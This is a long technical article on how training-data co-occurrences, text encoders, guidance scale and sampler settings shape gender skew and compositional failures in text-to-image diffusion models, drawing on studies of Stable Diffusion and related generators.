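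Few prompts match a training caption exactly, so the network has to generalize from captions with similar encodings. If the encoder places "nurse" nearer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse", the pictures of female nurses have more influence on the result. Suppose each of them counts twice as much as a picture of a male nurse. The 400 pictures of women then count as 800, and their share rises from 40% to 57% (800 out of 1,400) with no change in the generator's own training data. The word's placement would not have to matter if every prompt had its own encoding and the network had trained on plenty of examples of each, because it could then learn the right proportions.

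Kuchlous and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They assume that the network's output can change by at most L times the change in the encoded prompt. If "nurse" and "female nurse" are a distance d apart, the squared difference between their denoising directions is at most L²d² at any moment, and over a denoising period of length T it adds up to at most TL²d². A standard inequality converts this into a limit on the difference between the two sets of images:

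difference ≤ √T × L × d

Here a difference of 0 means that both prompts produce the same images equally often, and 1 means that they have no images in common. If the limit is 0.05, and pictures of male and female nurses hardly overlap, at most about 10% of the pictures for "nurse" can show men. The proof gives a useful limit only when the two encodings are extremely close, as the paper acknowledges, so it shows that bias can arise this way but not how much does.

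The encodings do lean in the expected directions. Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, measured the text encoder of a Stable Diffusion model and found "nurse" closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". For people in general the lean is towards men. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, took 418 captions containing "person" or "people" and made a feminine and a masculine version of each. They then compared the neutral version with the other two, first in the text encoding and again after the last denoising step, starting from the same random noise each time. These are the cosine similarities, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

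| Model | Text, feminine | Text, masculine | Denoised, feminine | Denoised, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.755 | 0.782 |

The neutral prompt is closer to the masculine one in every comparison. But between versions 1.4 and 2.0, the gap in the text encoding shrinks from 0.022 to 0.002, while the gap after denoising hardly changes. Either a tiny difference in the encoding is enough to produce the later gap, or the denoising network contributes most of it. The similarities alone don't show which explanation is right.

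Kuchlous and colleagues first found that, across 146 professions, those that the encoder placed closer to men tended to produce more pictures of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1. But the correlation was mild, and a skew in the training images could have caused it. So they trained a small generator from scratch on balanced data, with 6,000 synthetic pictures of men and 6,000 of women for each of three words, "nurse", "philosopher" and "person". They encoded the words with an older set of word vectors based on news text, in which "nurse" has a similarity of 0.441 to "woman" and 0.255 to "man", while "philosopher" is more similar to "man".

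The trained model produced 59.6% women for "nurse", 44.6% for "philosopher" and 50.4% for "person". All three results fit the hypothesis, but the evidence is weak. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, and two reviewers discarded the unclear ones, leaving 109 of 170 nurses. Without any bias, a split at least as uneven as the nurses' would occur about one time in twenty, and one at least as uneven as the philosophers' about one time in four. If male nurses came out blurred more often than female ones, discarding images would also have raised the share of women. I take these results as a sign that a biased encoder can skew images by itself, though probably by less than the large skews in commercial generators.

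The encoder's bias comes largely from its training data. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that the choice of dataset predicted their bias best, while architecture made little difference. Girrbach and colleagues cite work by Al Sahili and colleagues in which moving from LAION-400M to a larger dataset of two billion pairs doubled the gender skew of the resulting CLIP models.

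Many newer generators use a large language model as the encoder. Developers often add a system prompt, a fixed instruction that tells the language model how to interpret or expand what the user wrote. Park and colleagues found more demographic skew in four generators of this kind, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, than in four without a language model. The two groups also differ in their training images, so this comparison doesn't show that the encoder causes the extra skew. In a second test, the team changed only the system prompt. Removing it made the encodings of neutral occupation prompts less gendered. The team also converted the encodings back into text and often found gender words that the user hadn't written. The demographic attributes in that text matched those in the finished picture 64% of the time, although some of this agreement would arise by chance.

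However, the type of encoder doesn't determine the direction of the skew. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compared six open-weight generators on five hospital professions. Qwen-Image, which has a language model, and Stable Diffusion XL, which doesn't, both produced mostly men. FLUX.1-dev, which also doesn't have one, skewed female in most roles.

### Concepts that never appear together

Counting pairs captures only direct links. Suppose every picture captioned "phlebotomist" in a dataset shows an arm and a needle but no face, so the concept never co-occurs with "woman" or "man". If the captions often contain "nurse" as well, the two words will get similar encodings. A generator's portraits of phlebotomists will then probably resemble its portraits of nurses, with a similar gender balance. In the toy dataset, about 40% of them would show women, even though the pair frequency is zero.

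*Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) calls direct links between words first-order and links through shared neighbours second-order. It found that direct counts measure the bias in a body of text more accurately than similarities between word vectors, which mix the two. But both kinds of link matter for predicting what a trained model does, because the model works with the vectors.

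*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) reports that in one widely used set of word vectors, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". Hostesses have no particular connection with volleyball, so the link is probably gender. Removing words like "woman" from the captions would therefore leave part of the association in place.

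Indirect links seem to be weaker than direct ones. *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarity* (Lemaire and Denhière, 2008) built up word meanings from a text one paragraph at a time and recorded how the similarity of two words changed. It rose strongly when the words appeared together, fell when one appeared without the other, and rose slightly when they were linked only through other words. But there are many more indirect links, so their small effects may add up. Mansi and colleagues found that shifting one concept in an image generator also shifted related concepts.

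### The transfer experiment

Girrbach and colleagues ran the most extensive test of whether pair counts predict generated images, using the gender labels they had produced for LAION-400M. They took their social categories from two existing lists. Guilbeault and colleagues' list covers roles and occupations such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and So-B-IT has 405 keywords under headings such as appearance and healthcare. Removing words missing from a standard dictionary database left 3,710 categories.

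For each category, the researchers searched the captions, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generate images from the prompt "A picture of a …", filling in the category and adding the word "person" after adjectives. They counted an image only if software detected exactly one person and labelled that person male or female. They stopped generating images for a category once they had 100 usable ones or had made 500 attempts. At 100 usable images per category and model, the total would be 742,000.

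Some categories appear in too few captions to give a reliable share of women, so the analysis includes only those with at least 100 captions, which left 2,261 from the list of roles and 356 from So-B-IT. The team plotted the share of women in the data against the share in the generated images and fitted a straight line. The correlation was 0.80 for both models, and R², the proportion of the variation the line explains, was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4.

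They ran a similar test on CLIP models that had themselves been trained on LAION-400M. CLIP produces no pictures, so they measured how much closer each category's text was to images of women than to images of men:

bias = (mean similarity to women − mean similarity to men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

The result depended on the photographs used for comparison. R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 and the correlation from 0.75 to 0.84, with the highest values for pictures from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

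### What "60 to 70% of gender bias" means

It would be easy to conclude from this figure that 60 to 70% of the skew in images of nurses comes from the data and the rest from the model. R² says nothing of the kind. It is a statement about differences between categories:

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the line) / (squared distances from the average)

Both distances are sums over all the categories. R² would be 0 if the share of women in the data did not help predict their share in the images, and 1 if every category lay exactly on the line.

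Suppose women make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the training images for three occupations, and 10%, 50% and 90% of the generated ones. A straight line passes through all three points, so R² is 1, although the generator has doubled the distance from an even split for the first and third occupations. R² can also be 0 when the generator copies nearly the whole skew. This happens if women make up 10% of the training images for every occupation and 8%, 10% or 12% of the generated ones, because a training share that is the same for every occupation can't account for the small differences between them.

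With an R² of 0.64, predictions for individual categories can also be far off. The typical error is 0.6 times the standard deviation across categories, because 36% of the variance is unexplained and 0.6 is the square root of 0.36. If the share of women had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the typical error would be 18 points, so a prediction of 40% women would be compatible with an actual share of 22% or 58%. Generating only 100 images per category adds at most about five points of random error, which explains little of the total.

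Some occupations don't follow the pattern. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) compared occupations in LAION-5B with the output of Stable Diffusion in *Fair Diffusion*. "Teacher" was almost balanced in the data but skewed in the images, while "designer" was less skewed in the images than in the data.

Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the relationship for Stable Diffusion is S-shaped rather than linear, which would push the gender shares in the images towards the extremes. But fitting a cubic curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points. Many categories with mostly women in the data still produced images of mostly men, and no smooth curve fits those categories well. The researchers consider indirect co-occurrence a more promising explanation for the remaining variation.

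The fit was also weaker for some kinds of words, such as those in So-B-IT. This is probably because that list has more general adjectives, which often describe things other than people, as "bright" does in a caption about a kitchen. For 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, tested on CLIP, the correlation was positive but low. Nearly all of the crime words leaned towards men in both the data and the model, so the direction matched, but there was little variation for a linear fit to explain. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared often enough with people who were not White.

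Two features of the design could make the link look stronger than it is. One of the three models that supplied training labels for the dataset's gender classifier also labelled the generated images, so the dataset labels and the image labels may share some mistakes. More importantly, the experiment is correlational. Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of LAION-5B, and the text encoder in these early versions learned from OpenAI's unpublished data, but the experiment uses counts from LAION-400M in place of both. If all three collections pair "nurse" with women because they come from the same web, the LAION-400M count would predict the output whichever collection was responsible. The CLIP results are less affected by this problem, since those models did learn from LAION-400M.

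The two generators are also old by now, but later ones still produce skewed output. Gupta and Brown found that four generations of Stable Diffusion, from 1.5 to 3 Medium, underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average compared with the US workforce. This doesn't show whether pair counts still predict the output as well, which is harder to test for generators whose training data is unpublished.

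### Evidence from controlled training data

Researchers must change the pairings and keep everything else the same to show that the pairings cause the skew. Each study so far has done only part of this. Zhang and colleagues knew exactly what data their generators had trained on, and the output matched it closely, but they did not change the datasets or use prompts. Kuchlous and colleagues kept the data balanced and let the encoder's output vary from word to word.

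Another approach is to continue training an existing generator on new pairings. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023) did so with synthetic images, about 35,600 of which were balanced across light, medium and dark skin. Before this, Stable Diffusion XL produced light skin in 91% of cases. The paper reports that the extra training reduced some common social and racial biases, which is causal evidence that new pairings can shift the output. It is weaker evidence about where the original skew came from, because brief training on balanced images might also mask a bias that arose in the encoder.

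Balanced data doesn't always give balanced output. In *Gaussian Harmony* (2023), a face generator trained on a balanced dataset produced larger shares of men and White faces than its training data contained. The generator used no captions or text encoder, so part of the skew must have come from how the network was trained or sampled, or from the software that labelled the faces.

Researchers already vary the frequencies of neutral concepts directly. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) trained models on pairs of datasets, one uniform and one skewed, with controlled numbers of objects, angles between them, and colours. In the skewed set for colours, some sphere colours were more common than others while the cube colours stayed even, which separates the effect of one frequency from the rest. However, the study tests whether a model learns to draw such scenes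 correctly, not what it adds when a prompt leaves details unspecified.

To apply the same design to nurses, one could train a generator five times, with women in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the nurse images, and keep the captions, the encoder and all the other images fixed. None of these studies did that for an occupation and gender. If the share of women in the output matched the share in the data at every setting, the conditional frequency would be the whole explanation. If the output share were, say, ten percentage points higher at the middle settings, the encoder would be the first thing to check, by repeating the runs with a different one.

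## Do generators exaggerate the imbalances in their data?

Several studies have found that generated images are more skewed than the training images, although a generator that has learned its training data should reproduce a skew without enlarging it. Seshadri and colleagues call this the bias amplification paradox, and later work on the question usually starts from their study of Stable Diffusion. Exaggeration is unexpected because it raises the error that training minimizes. Suppose 75% of the engineers in the data are men, and count each man as 1 and each woman as 0. Always predicting 0.75 gives an average squared error of 0.1875, while always predicting 0.90 gives 0.21.

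### Measuring amplification

The team chose 62 occupations, searched the English part of LAION-5B for captions naming each one, and drew 500 random examples per occupation. They also wrote four gender-neutral prompts: "A photo of the face of a …", "A portrait photo of a …", "A photo of a … smiling" and "A photo of a … at work". With the default guidance scale of 7.5 and 50 denoising steps, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 each generated 500 images per occupation and prompt, for a total of 248,000.

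The team used CLIP to label the gender of people in both the training and generated images. They kept an image only if it showed a single face and CLIP was at least 90% confident. Seven people also labelled 200 of the images, and CLIP's labels matched their majority vote 98% of the time.

If G is the percentage of women in the generated images for an occupation and T is the percentage in the training images, then

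amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

The result is how many percentage points further the output is from an even split than the data is. In the engineer example, women make up 25% of the training data and 10% of the output, which are 25 and 40 points from an even split, so the result is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

Smith and colleagues use the same two figures to illustrate amplification, but Seshadri and colleagues' detailed results are more extreme. Women made up 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample and between 0% and 2.6% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, depending on the prompt, an amplification of 18 to 21 percentage points.

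Over all occupations and prompts, the average was 12.57 points for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5. Individual occupations varied enormously around it. These six all had about 30% women in the training sample, and the output is from version 1.4 with the "face of" prompt:

| Occupation | Women in training images | Women in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | 31.2% | 0.6% |
| Architect | 31.4% | 4.2% |
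| Lawyer | 27.6% | 26.5% |
| Accountant | 29.8% | 29.5% |
| Writer | 30.2% | 73.3% |
| Surgeon | 30.2% | 82.5% |

Random error in a sample of 500 is about two points, so it explains almost none of this.

The formula understates changes like those for writers and surgeons. The share of women among surgeons changed by 52 points, but its distance from an even split grew by only 13. The team excluded any occupation whose skew changed direction, reasoning that such a change is neither amplification nor its opposite. With version 1.4, nine occupations changed direction for every prompt. One was "supervisor", which went from 65% women in training to between 5 and 18% in the output. The average of 12.57 points covers only the occupations that kept their direction, so it omits this shift, one of the largest in the study.

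### Gender words in captions

The prompts never mention gender, but 59.5% of the training captions do, through words like "woman", pronouns or first names. People mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Across occupations, the larger the share of women in the pictures, the less often the captions identified them as women (a correlation of −0.46).

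Comparing the generator's output with all the training images overstates amplification, because some training captions state gender and the prompt does not. In the training sample, 17.6% of mechanics were women, while the generator produced 1.6% for the "face of" prompt, an apparent amplification of 16 points. Removing the captions that state gender removes 68% of the women but only 30% of the men, which leaves about 9% women and cuts the gap by about half.

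In the engineer example, women make up only 10% of the training images whose captions don't state gender, so the apparent exaggeration disappears entirely. If 59.5% of the captions for engineers state gender, women must make up about 35% of the engineers in that group. A generator that matched the data perfectly in both groups would still produce 10% women for "engineer", because that prompt doesn't state gender. The paper's title alludes to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data vanishes or reverses within its subgroups.

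Captions and prompts also differ in other ways. Many of the training captions with the word "president" are about the heads of companies and associations, whereas the images generated from the prompt mostly showed national leaders, often American ones. To reduce such differences, the team compared the output with the 500 captions for each occupation that were most similar to the prompt. They measured similarity with a separate text model so that the biases of CLIP's text encoder would not influence the selection.

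The average amplification fell with each correction:

| Training images used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both corrections | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Finally, the team used the training captions themselves as prompts, generating ten images for each. Amplification in version 1.4 dropped to 0.68 points, but over half of those captions state the gender, and the generator followed them 98% of the time, which left little room for amplification. The figure for captions without gender words, 2.05 points, is more informative. Paraphrasing the captions gave similar results (0.69 points overall and 2.49 without gender words), so the generator had not simply memorized the originals.

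### What the captions don't explain

With both corrections, about a third of the original 12.57 points remained, mostly because of particular prompt wordings. The remainder was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of a …", which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of a …". The portrait wording also produced far fewer women in some occupations. Attorneys were 43% women with the "face of" prompt, 9% with "portrait photo" and 65% with "at work", so a study that used only one of these prompts could have found that the generator shows attorneys as mostly men or mostly women.

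Some gender information probably survived the filter, because captions hint at gender through clothing or activities, and the software that recognized first names works less well for names from outside Europe and the United States. The text encoder may also contribute to the remaining amplification, but Seshadri and colleagues could not separate its effect. They kept the guidance scale at its default throughout, so they could not measure how much guidance contributes.

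Measured amplification also depends on how researchers select the training images. Zhang and colleagues point out that a keyword search misses relevant images whose captions don't contain the keyword. Friedrich and colleagues, who reported amplification in "Fair Diffusion", instead selected images by their similarity to the prompt. This method finds pictures of engineers whose captions never say "engineer", but if the similarity model places "engineer" closer to men, it will select too many men and make the amplification look smaller than it is. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence from both studies inconclusive. Their own generators, which used neither text nor guidance, stayed close to the balance in their training data, so text and guidance are the most likely sources of any real amplification.

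Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produces almost no women for the prompt "a photo of a technician", even though nearly a third of the technicians it trained on were women. The correction helps explain this gap but doesn't make the generated pictures less skewed. It suggests that much of the problem lies in which training pictures have plain captions.

### Activities and workforce figures

Girrbach and colleagues extended the question to everyday activities by comparing images from their five newer generators with LAION-400M. Their prompts were gender-neutral, so the comparison has the same problem as the one for occupations. Captions may say "woman repairing a car" more often than "man repairing a car". Unless the comparison uses only captions that also omit gender, the training images will seem to contain more women than a neutral prompt should produce, and a faithful generator will appear to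 exaggerate the imbalance. In their later transfer experiment, they counted every caption containing the relevant word, which is suitable for measuring correlation but not amplification.

A second problem applies only to newer generators like Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Their training data is not public, so LAION-400M can only stand in for it. If such a model shows fewer women repairing cars than LAION-400M does, the model may have exaggerated the skew, or its developers may have trained it on more skewed data. The comparison is useful for finding activities with an unusually strong skew, but it is much weaker evidence of amplification than a comparison with the model's own training images.

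Other papers measure "amplification" against the workforce. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated images with labour statistics for 75 professions. The images were significantly more male than the workforce in stereotypically male professions, but did not differ significantly from it in stereotypically female ones. This result shows how well the images reflect society, but not whether the generators exaggerated the imbalances in their data, because a generator could produce the same result by copying a dataset in which men are overrepresented.

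### How guidance enlarges a skew

The guidance scale offers a way out of the paradox, because it changes the proportions after training is over. The guidance rule, empty + w × (prompt − empty), combines a prediction made without the prompt and one made with it. Each prediction also indicates the direction in which images become more probable, which is the gradient (∇) of the logarithm of the probability. Write p(x | y) for the probability of an image x given the prompt y, and p(x) for its probability without a prompt. The rule then becomes

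∇ log p(x) + w × [∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)] = ∇ log [p(x | y)^w / p(x)^(w − 1)]

The right-hand side is the direction for a distribution in which the probability of an image is proportional to p(x | y)^w / p(x)^(w − 1). At w = 1 this is the ordinary distribution for the prompt. Higher values of w favour images that are much more probable with the prompt than without it. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) defines w so that the ordinary distribution is at w = 0, and the formula becomes p(x | y)^(1 + w) / p(x)^w. Its w = 1 is therefore w = 2 here.

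Suppose 75% of the training images for "engineer" show men, compared with 50% of all images of people. At a guidance scale of 2, ignoring everything about the images except gender, the weights are

men: 0.75² / 0.5 = 1.125

women: 0.25² / 0.5 = 0.125

Men's share of the output is 1.125 / 1.25, or 90%, so the output is more skewed than the data even if the network learned the 75% perfectly. At a scale of 3, the share rises to 96%.

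The calculation is easier to generalize with odds, meaning the number of men per woman:

guided odds = prompt odds × (prompt odds / overall odds)^(w − 1)

In the example, the prompt odds are 3 and the overall odds are 1, so the guided odds at w = 2 are 9. If the overall odds were also 3, the fraction would be 1 and guidance would not change the proportions at any scale. Guidance increases the share of whichever group is more common with the prompt than without it, which isn't always the majority group.

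In the toy dataset, women make up 40% of the nurses but only 25% of the people overall, so the prompt doubles the odds of a woman, from 1/3 to 2/3. At w = 2, guidance doubles them again to 4/3, which gives 57% women. At w = 3, the share is 73%. With guidance, a generator trained on mostly male nurses therefore draws mostly female ones. The conditional frequency (40%) predicts the share of women without guidance, while PMI, which was higher for women than for men, predicts whether guidance will raise or lower that share.

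If 95% of boat images contain water, compared with 10% of all images, the same formula at w = 2 reduces the share of boat images without water from one in 20 to about one in 3,250.

### Why the formula is only approximate

The program applies guidance at every step, mostly to noisy images. Tilting the distributions of noisy images is not the same as tilting the distribution of clean images and then adding noise, so the generated images follow a different distribution from the one in the formula, sometimes a very different one.

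At Stable Diffusion's default guidance scale of 7.5, the formula's predictions are implausibly extreme. If men make up 55% of the people overall, as in LAION-400M, it predicts that women will be about 1% or less of the people generated for each of the six occupations in the earlier table. Women were 0.6% of the generated technicians, which is close to the prediction, but their share of lawyers and accountants was nearly the same as in the training sample. Part of the discrepancy may come from the captions, since pictures with captions like the prompt can have a different gender balance from the full sample.

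Roos and colleagues found a clearer failure of the formula. They trained small diffusion models on Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own background colour. In one version, 90% of the nines had a grey background. According to the formula, strong guidance should give nearly every nine a grey background. At a guidance scale of 13 (12 in their notation), none of the nines had one.

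The proposed explanation is that guidance pushes an image away from the average of the training images. The average of the ten colours is close to grey, so guidance pushes images towards vivid colours such as red, green and blue. Guidance did strengthen the pairings between digits and those colours, but it weakened the pairings between digits and in-between colours such as orange and rose. An attribute that resembles the dataset's average can therefore become rarer under strong guidance, even if it is strongly associated with the prompt.

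To avoid this complication, the researchers switched to two digits with red and green backgrounds, which lie symmetrically around the average. They measured bias as the share of images with the usual pairing. In this simpler case, bias rose with guidance, as the formula predicts, from below the training data's level at low settings to above it at high settings.

The skew also rose with guidance for BFFHQ, a dataset of faces in which most young people are women and most old people are men. It is hard to tell how much of this was amplification, because the paper gives two values for the share of images in the dataset with the usual pairing: 95% in the description of the dataset and 99.5% in the captions of the guidance plots. If 97% of a model's faces had the usual pairing, the model would have amplified the skew if the first value is right, but reduced it if the second is. The paper may have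 used two versions of the dataset, though it describes only one. The finding that the skew rises with guidance holds either way.

### Reconciling the two results

Guidance can enlarge a skew, but Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification at a guidance scale of 7.5 when they used training captions as prompts. This may be because guidance acts on each prompt separately, and its effects can cancel out across many different prompts.

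Suppose half of the captions for an occupation describe scenes in which 90% of the people are men, and the other half describe scenes in which 40% are. If men make up half of the people overall, guidance at w = 2 changes these shares to 99% and 31%, but the average stays at 65%. A count for the whole occupation therefore shows no amplification, even though each type of scene has become more imbalanced. With a single short prompt that covers all the scenes, guidance raises the share of men from 65% to 78%.

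An effect of guidance would explain why detailed captions gave lower amplification than short prompts, but these studies did not test it. Seshadri and colleagues had the training data for comparison but never varied the guidance scale. Roos and colleagues varied the sampler settings in Stable Diffusion but had no figure for the skew in its training data. Repeating the test of 62 occupations with the guidance scale set to w = 1 would show how much of the remaining amplification comes from guidance, without retraining the model.

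### Steps and added noise

The number of denoising steps also affects the skew. Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and used between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men rose with the number of steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. Each setting had at least 673 usable images, so the random error is less than one percentage point.

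This result shows that the same trained network can produce noticeably different proportions, but it doesn't show amplification, because there is no matching figure for lawyers in the training data. A score that predicts which images people prefer stopped improving early, while the skew kept growing, so someone choosing the number of steps by eye would not notice the change.

On the coloured digits, where the researchers knew the skew in the data, a model's images were less skewed than the data when it generated them in few steps and more skewed when it used many. They suspect that fewer, larger steps cause numerical errors early on, which push some images towards rarer combinations of digit and colour, and that later steps repair the visible damage without changing the colour back.

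Some samplers also add fresh noise between steps, and more of this noise led to a stronger skew. In the small models, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added noise. Noise had little effect at the very beginning, before the background colour was settled, or at the end, when only details remained. The researchers think that between these stages, a random jump is more likely to land on a path to the common pairing than to the rare one, because most paths lead to the common pairing.

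That explanation is still a hypothesis, and it is incomplete. If a network had learned its data perfectly and the steps were small enough, jumps in both directions would balance out, and adding noise would not change the proportions. A lasting effect therefore points to errors in the network, which affect the output more with some samplers than with others.

Roos and colleagues suggest that the output with a very large number of steps best represents what a network has learned. By that standard, the digit models had learned an exaggerated version of their data, and the lower skew with few steps was an error that happened to reduce the imbalance. A measurement of amplification therefore applies to a model together with its sampler, guidance scale and number of steps. Two teams can test the same model against the same data with different settings and correctly reach different conclusions about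 whether it amplifies bias.

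## What happens when a prompt asks for a rare pairing?

Training data contains very few examples of rare pairings such as "a boat in a living room", so an image generator has to build the picture from what it has learned about boats and living rooms separately. Because it has learned to associate boats with water, it may add water even though the prompt specifies the setting. A generator that had learned its data perfectly would follow the prompt, however few such pictures the data contained.

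### How the pictures go wrong

Sometimes the unusual concept is missing from the image. *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 both left out the horns when prompted for "a horned elephant".

Sometimes the generator puts the requested attribute in the wrong place. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for pandas in unusual colours, and it put the colour in the background or the lighting. "A butterfly shaped bowl" can produce an ordinary bowl with a separate butterfly. The generator can also blend two concepts until one is unrecognizable, as when "a thorny dolphin" becomes a spiky creature that doesn't look like a dolphin.

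An image generator can reverse the relation a prompt asks for. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, trained small generators on photographs of two objects side by side. For "plate left of cup", one of them drew the cup on the left. Such swaps were the most common error, occurring in 42% of the images they sorted by type, while 14% of those images were correct.

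An image generator can also draw the usual version of the scene instead. For "a butterfly is in a bee's hive", FLUX.1 often draws a butterfly on a flower. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) calls this a contextual contradiction. The model associates butterflies with flowers, which don't fit inside a hive, even though a butterfly could be in one. The paper also maps which parts of a picture each word influenced. For "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" influenced the area around the hand, but "writing" had the stronger influence, and the model drew her holding a pen.

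The named generators in these examples date from 2022 to 2024, and some of the newest ones do much better.

### Who does what to whom

Early generators could draw an astronaut riding a horse but usually failed at a horse riding an astronaut. The obvious explanation is that the training data contains many images of people riding horses and none of the reverse. Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, tested this idea on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They ran a grammar parser over about 1.37 billion training captions and found a subject, verb and object in roughly 10% of them. They then wrote 769 prompts for relations of varying frequency, generated one image for each, and had five people rate how well it matched the prompt, converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

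More frequent relations came out better. Of the relations with more than 100 examples whose reverse never appeared, 18 out of 26 succeeded, meaning an average rating above 0.75. The paper's abstract adds that a common relation makes its reverse harder to draw, so the more often "astronaut riding horse" appears, the worse "horse riding astronaut" comes out. The detailed results support this only in part. The table gives the change in rating for each tenfold increase in frequency, holding the frequencies of the individual words constant:

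| Relation in the prompt | Effect of its own frequency | Effect of the reverse's frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, reverse never seen | +0.31 | – |
| The more common of two seen orders | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| The less common of two seen orders | +0.14 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Never seen, reverse seen | – | −0.06 (not significant) |

"Horse riding astronaut" belongs in one of the last two rows, where the reverse order had little measurable effect. The effect is strong for prompts like "astronaut riding horse", which get lower ratings when the unusual order is also fairly frequent. Lovering and Pavlick found no strong evidence that "horse riding astronaut" fails because "astronaut riding horse" is common. They suggest that lower ratings for the unusual orders may have weakened the effect. But those ratings averaged 0.46 for the less common orders and 0.44 for the unseen ones, so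 they could have fallen further.

For relations the model had never seen, the usual role of each word was a better predictor. "A ball chasing a dog" fails more because balls are usually the object of an action across all kinds of captions than because dogs chase balls. The rating fell by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in how often the prompt's subject appeared elsewhere as an object. A concept can therefore be strongly paired with a role as well as with another concept, and a count of captions containing both "horse" and "astronaut" would not show this.

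Rare and frequent relations also failed in different ways. In a sample of failed images for relations with at most three examples, five out of six showed only the subject or only the object. Failed images for frequent relations included most of the things in the prompt, but the action was often wrong.

The counts are noisy. Of 100 checked captions that the parser had accepted, 36 contained no real subject-verb-object relation. The study is also observational, and relations that people photograph often may simply be easier to draw. Researchers avoid both problems when they train a model on a dataset whose contents they choose.

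### Training on chosen combinations

Okawa and colleagues trained small diffusion models on pictures of a single shape, which could be a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training data contained four of the eight possible combinations: a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one property. The models received a three-digit code instead of a text prompt, so a text encoder could not affect the results. The team then requested the four held-out combinations.

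The models learned to draw the trained combinations first. At around the 20th pass through the data, they learned the held-out shapes that differ from a trained shape in only one property. They learned the small blue triangle, which differs from every trained shape in at least two properties, at around the 40th pass.

That last success came suddenly. The paper proposes that this is because a picture is right only if all three properties are right, so the chances of getting each one right multiply. If a model gets each property right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right only 22% of the time. At 90% each, it gets all three right 73% of the time. Steady progress on the separate properties can therefore look like a jump in the ability to combine them.

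About ten examples of large blue circles were enough for the model to learn to change the colour. It learned to change the shape only with a minimum number of large red triangles. Held-out combinations needed more examples than trained ones.

In another test, the training data contained large circles in both colours, a large red triangle and a small blue triangle, so the only small shape was a triangle. When asked for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle, even though it had trained on circles. Shapes carry no social meaning, but a dataset in which every nurse is a woman pairs a job with a gender in the same way. Further training on large blue triangles didn't help, and further training on small circles overwrote what the model had learned.

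The order of learning partly carried over to photographs of celebrities, where the three properties were gender, smiling and hair colour. Men were rarer than women in that data, and the model learned to draw them later, especially in combinations far from the training examples.

Chang and colleagues asked what a dataset must contain for a model to learn a relation in general. They stacked pairs of icons, with captions saying which was on top, and varied the number of icons from 30 to 90. The models trained on some of the ordered pairs, and the test used all the others. The team measured three properties of each training set:

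- Coverage is the share of all possible ordered pairs that the set contains.
- Completeness is the share of icons that appear at least once in a given position, averaged over the positions.
- Balance measures how evenly each icon is split between the positions.

For one icon that appears on top in a share p of its pictures, the balance is

balance = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 for an icon that is on top in half of its pictures, 0.47 for one on top in 90% of them, and 0 for one that is always on top.

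Coverage predicted success poorly. One training set gave better results than four others that covered far more pairs. Completeness in the pictures, meaning that every icon appeared in every position, mattered most. Without it, accuracy on new pairs never reached 100%, and with few icons it stayed below 50%. Higher balance also helped, and with complete and balanced data the models drew every new pair correctly. A web crawl can therefore add millions of pictures of boats on water without showing a model what a boat looks like underneath something.

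The team repeated the experiment with 308 photographs of 15 objects and the relations "left of" and "right of". Three of the training sets showed every object on both sides and covered 44 to 49% of the possible pairs. Accuracy on new pairs rose with balance:

| Balance | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | 10.2% |
| 0.88 | 28.5% |
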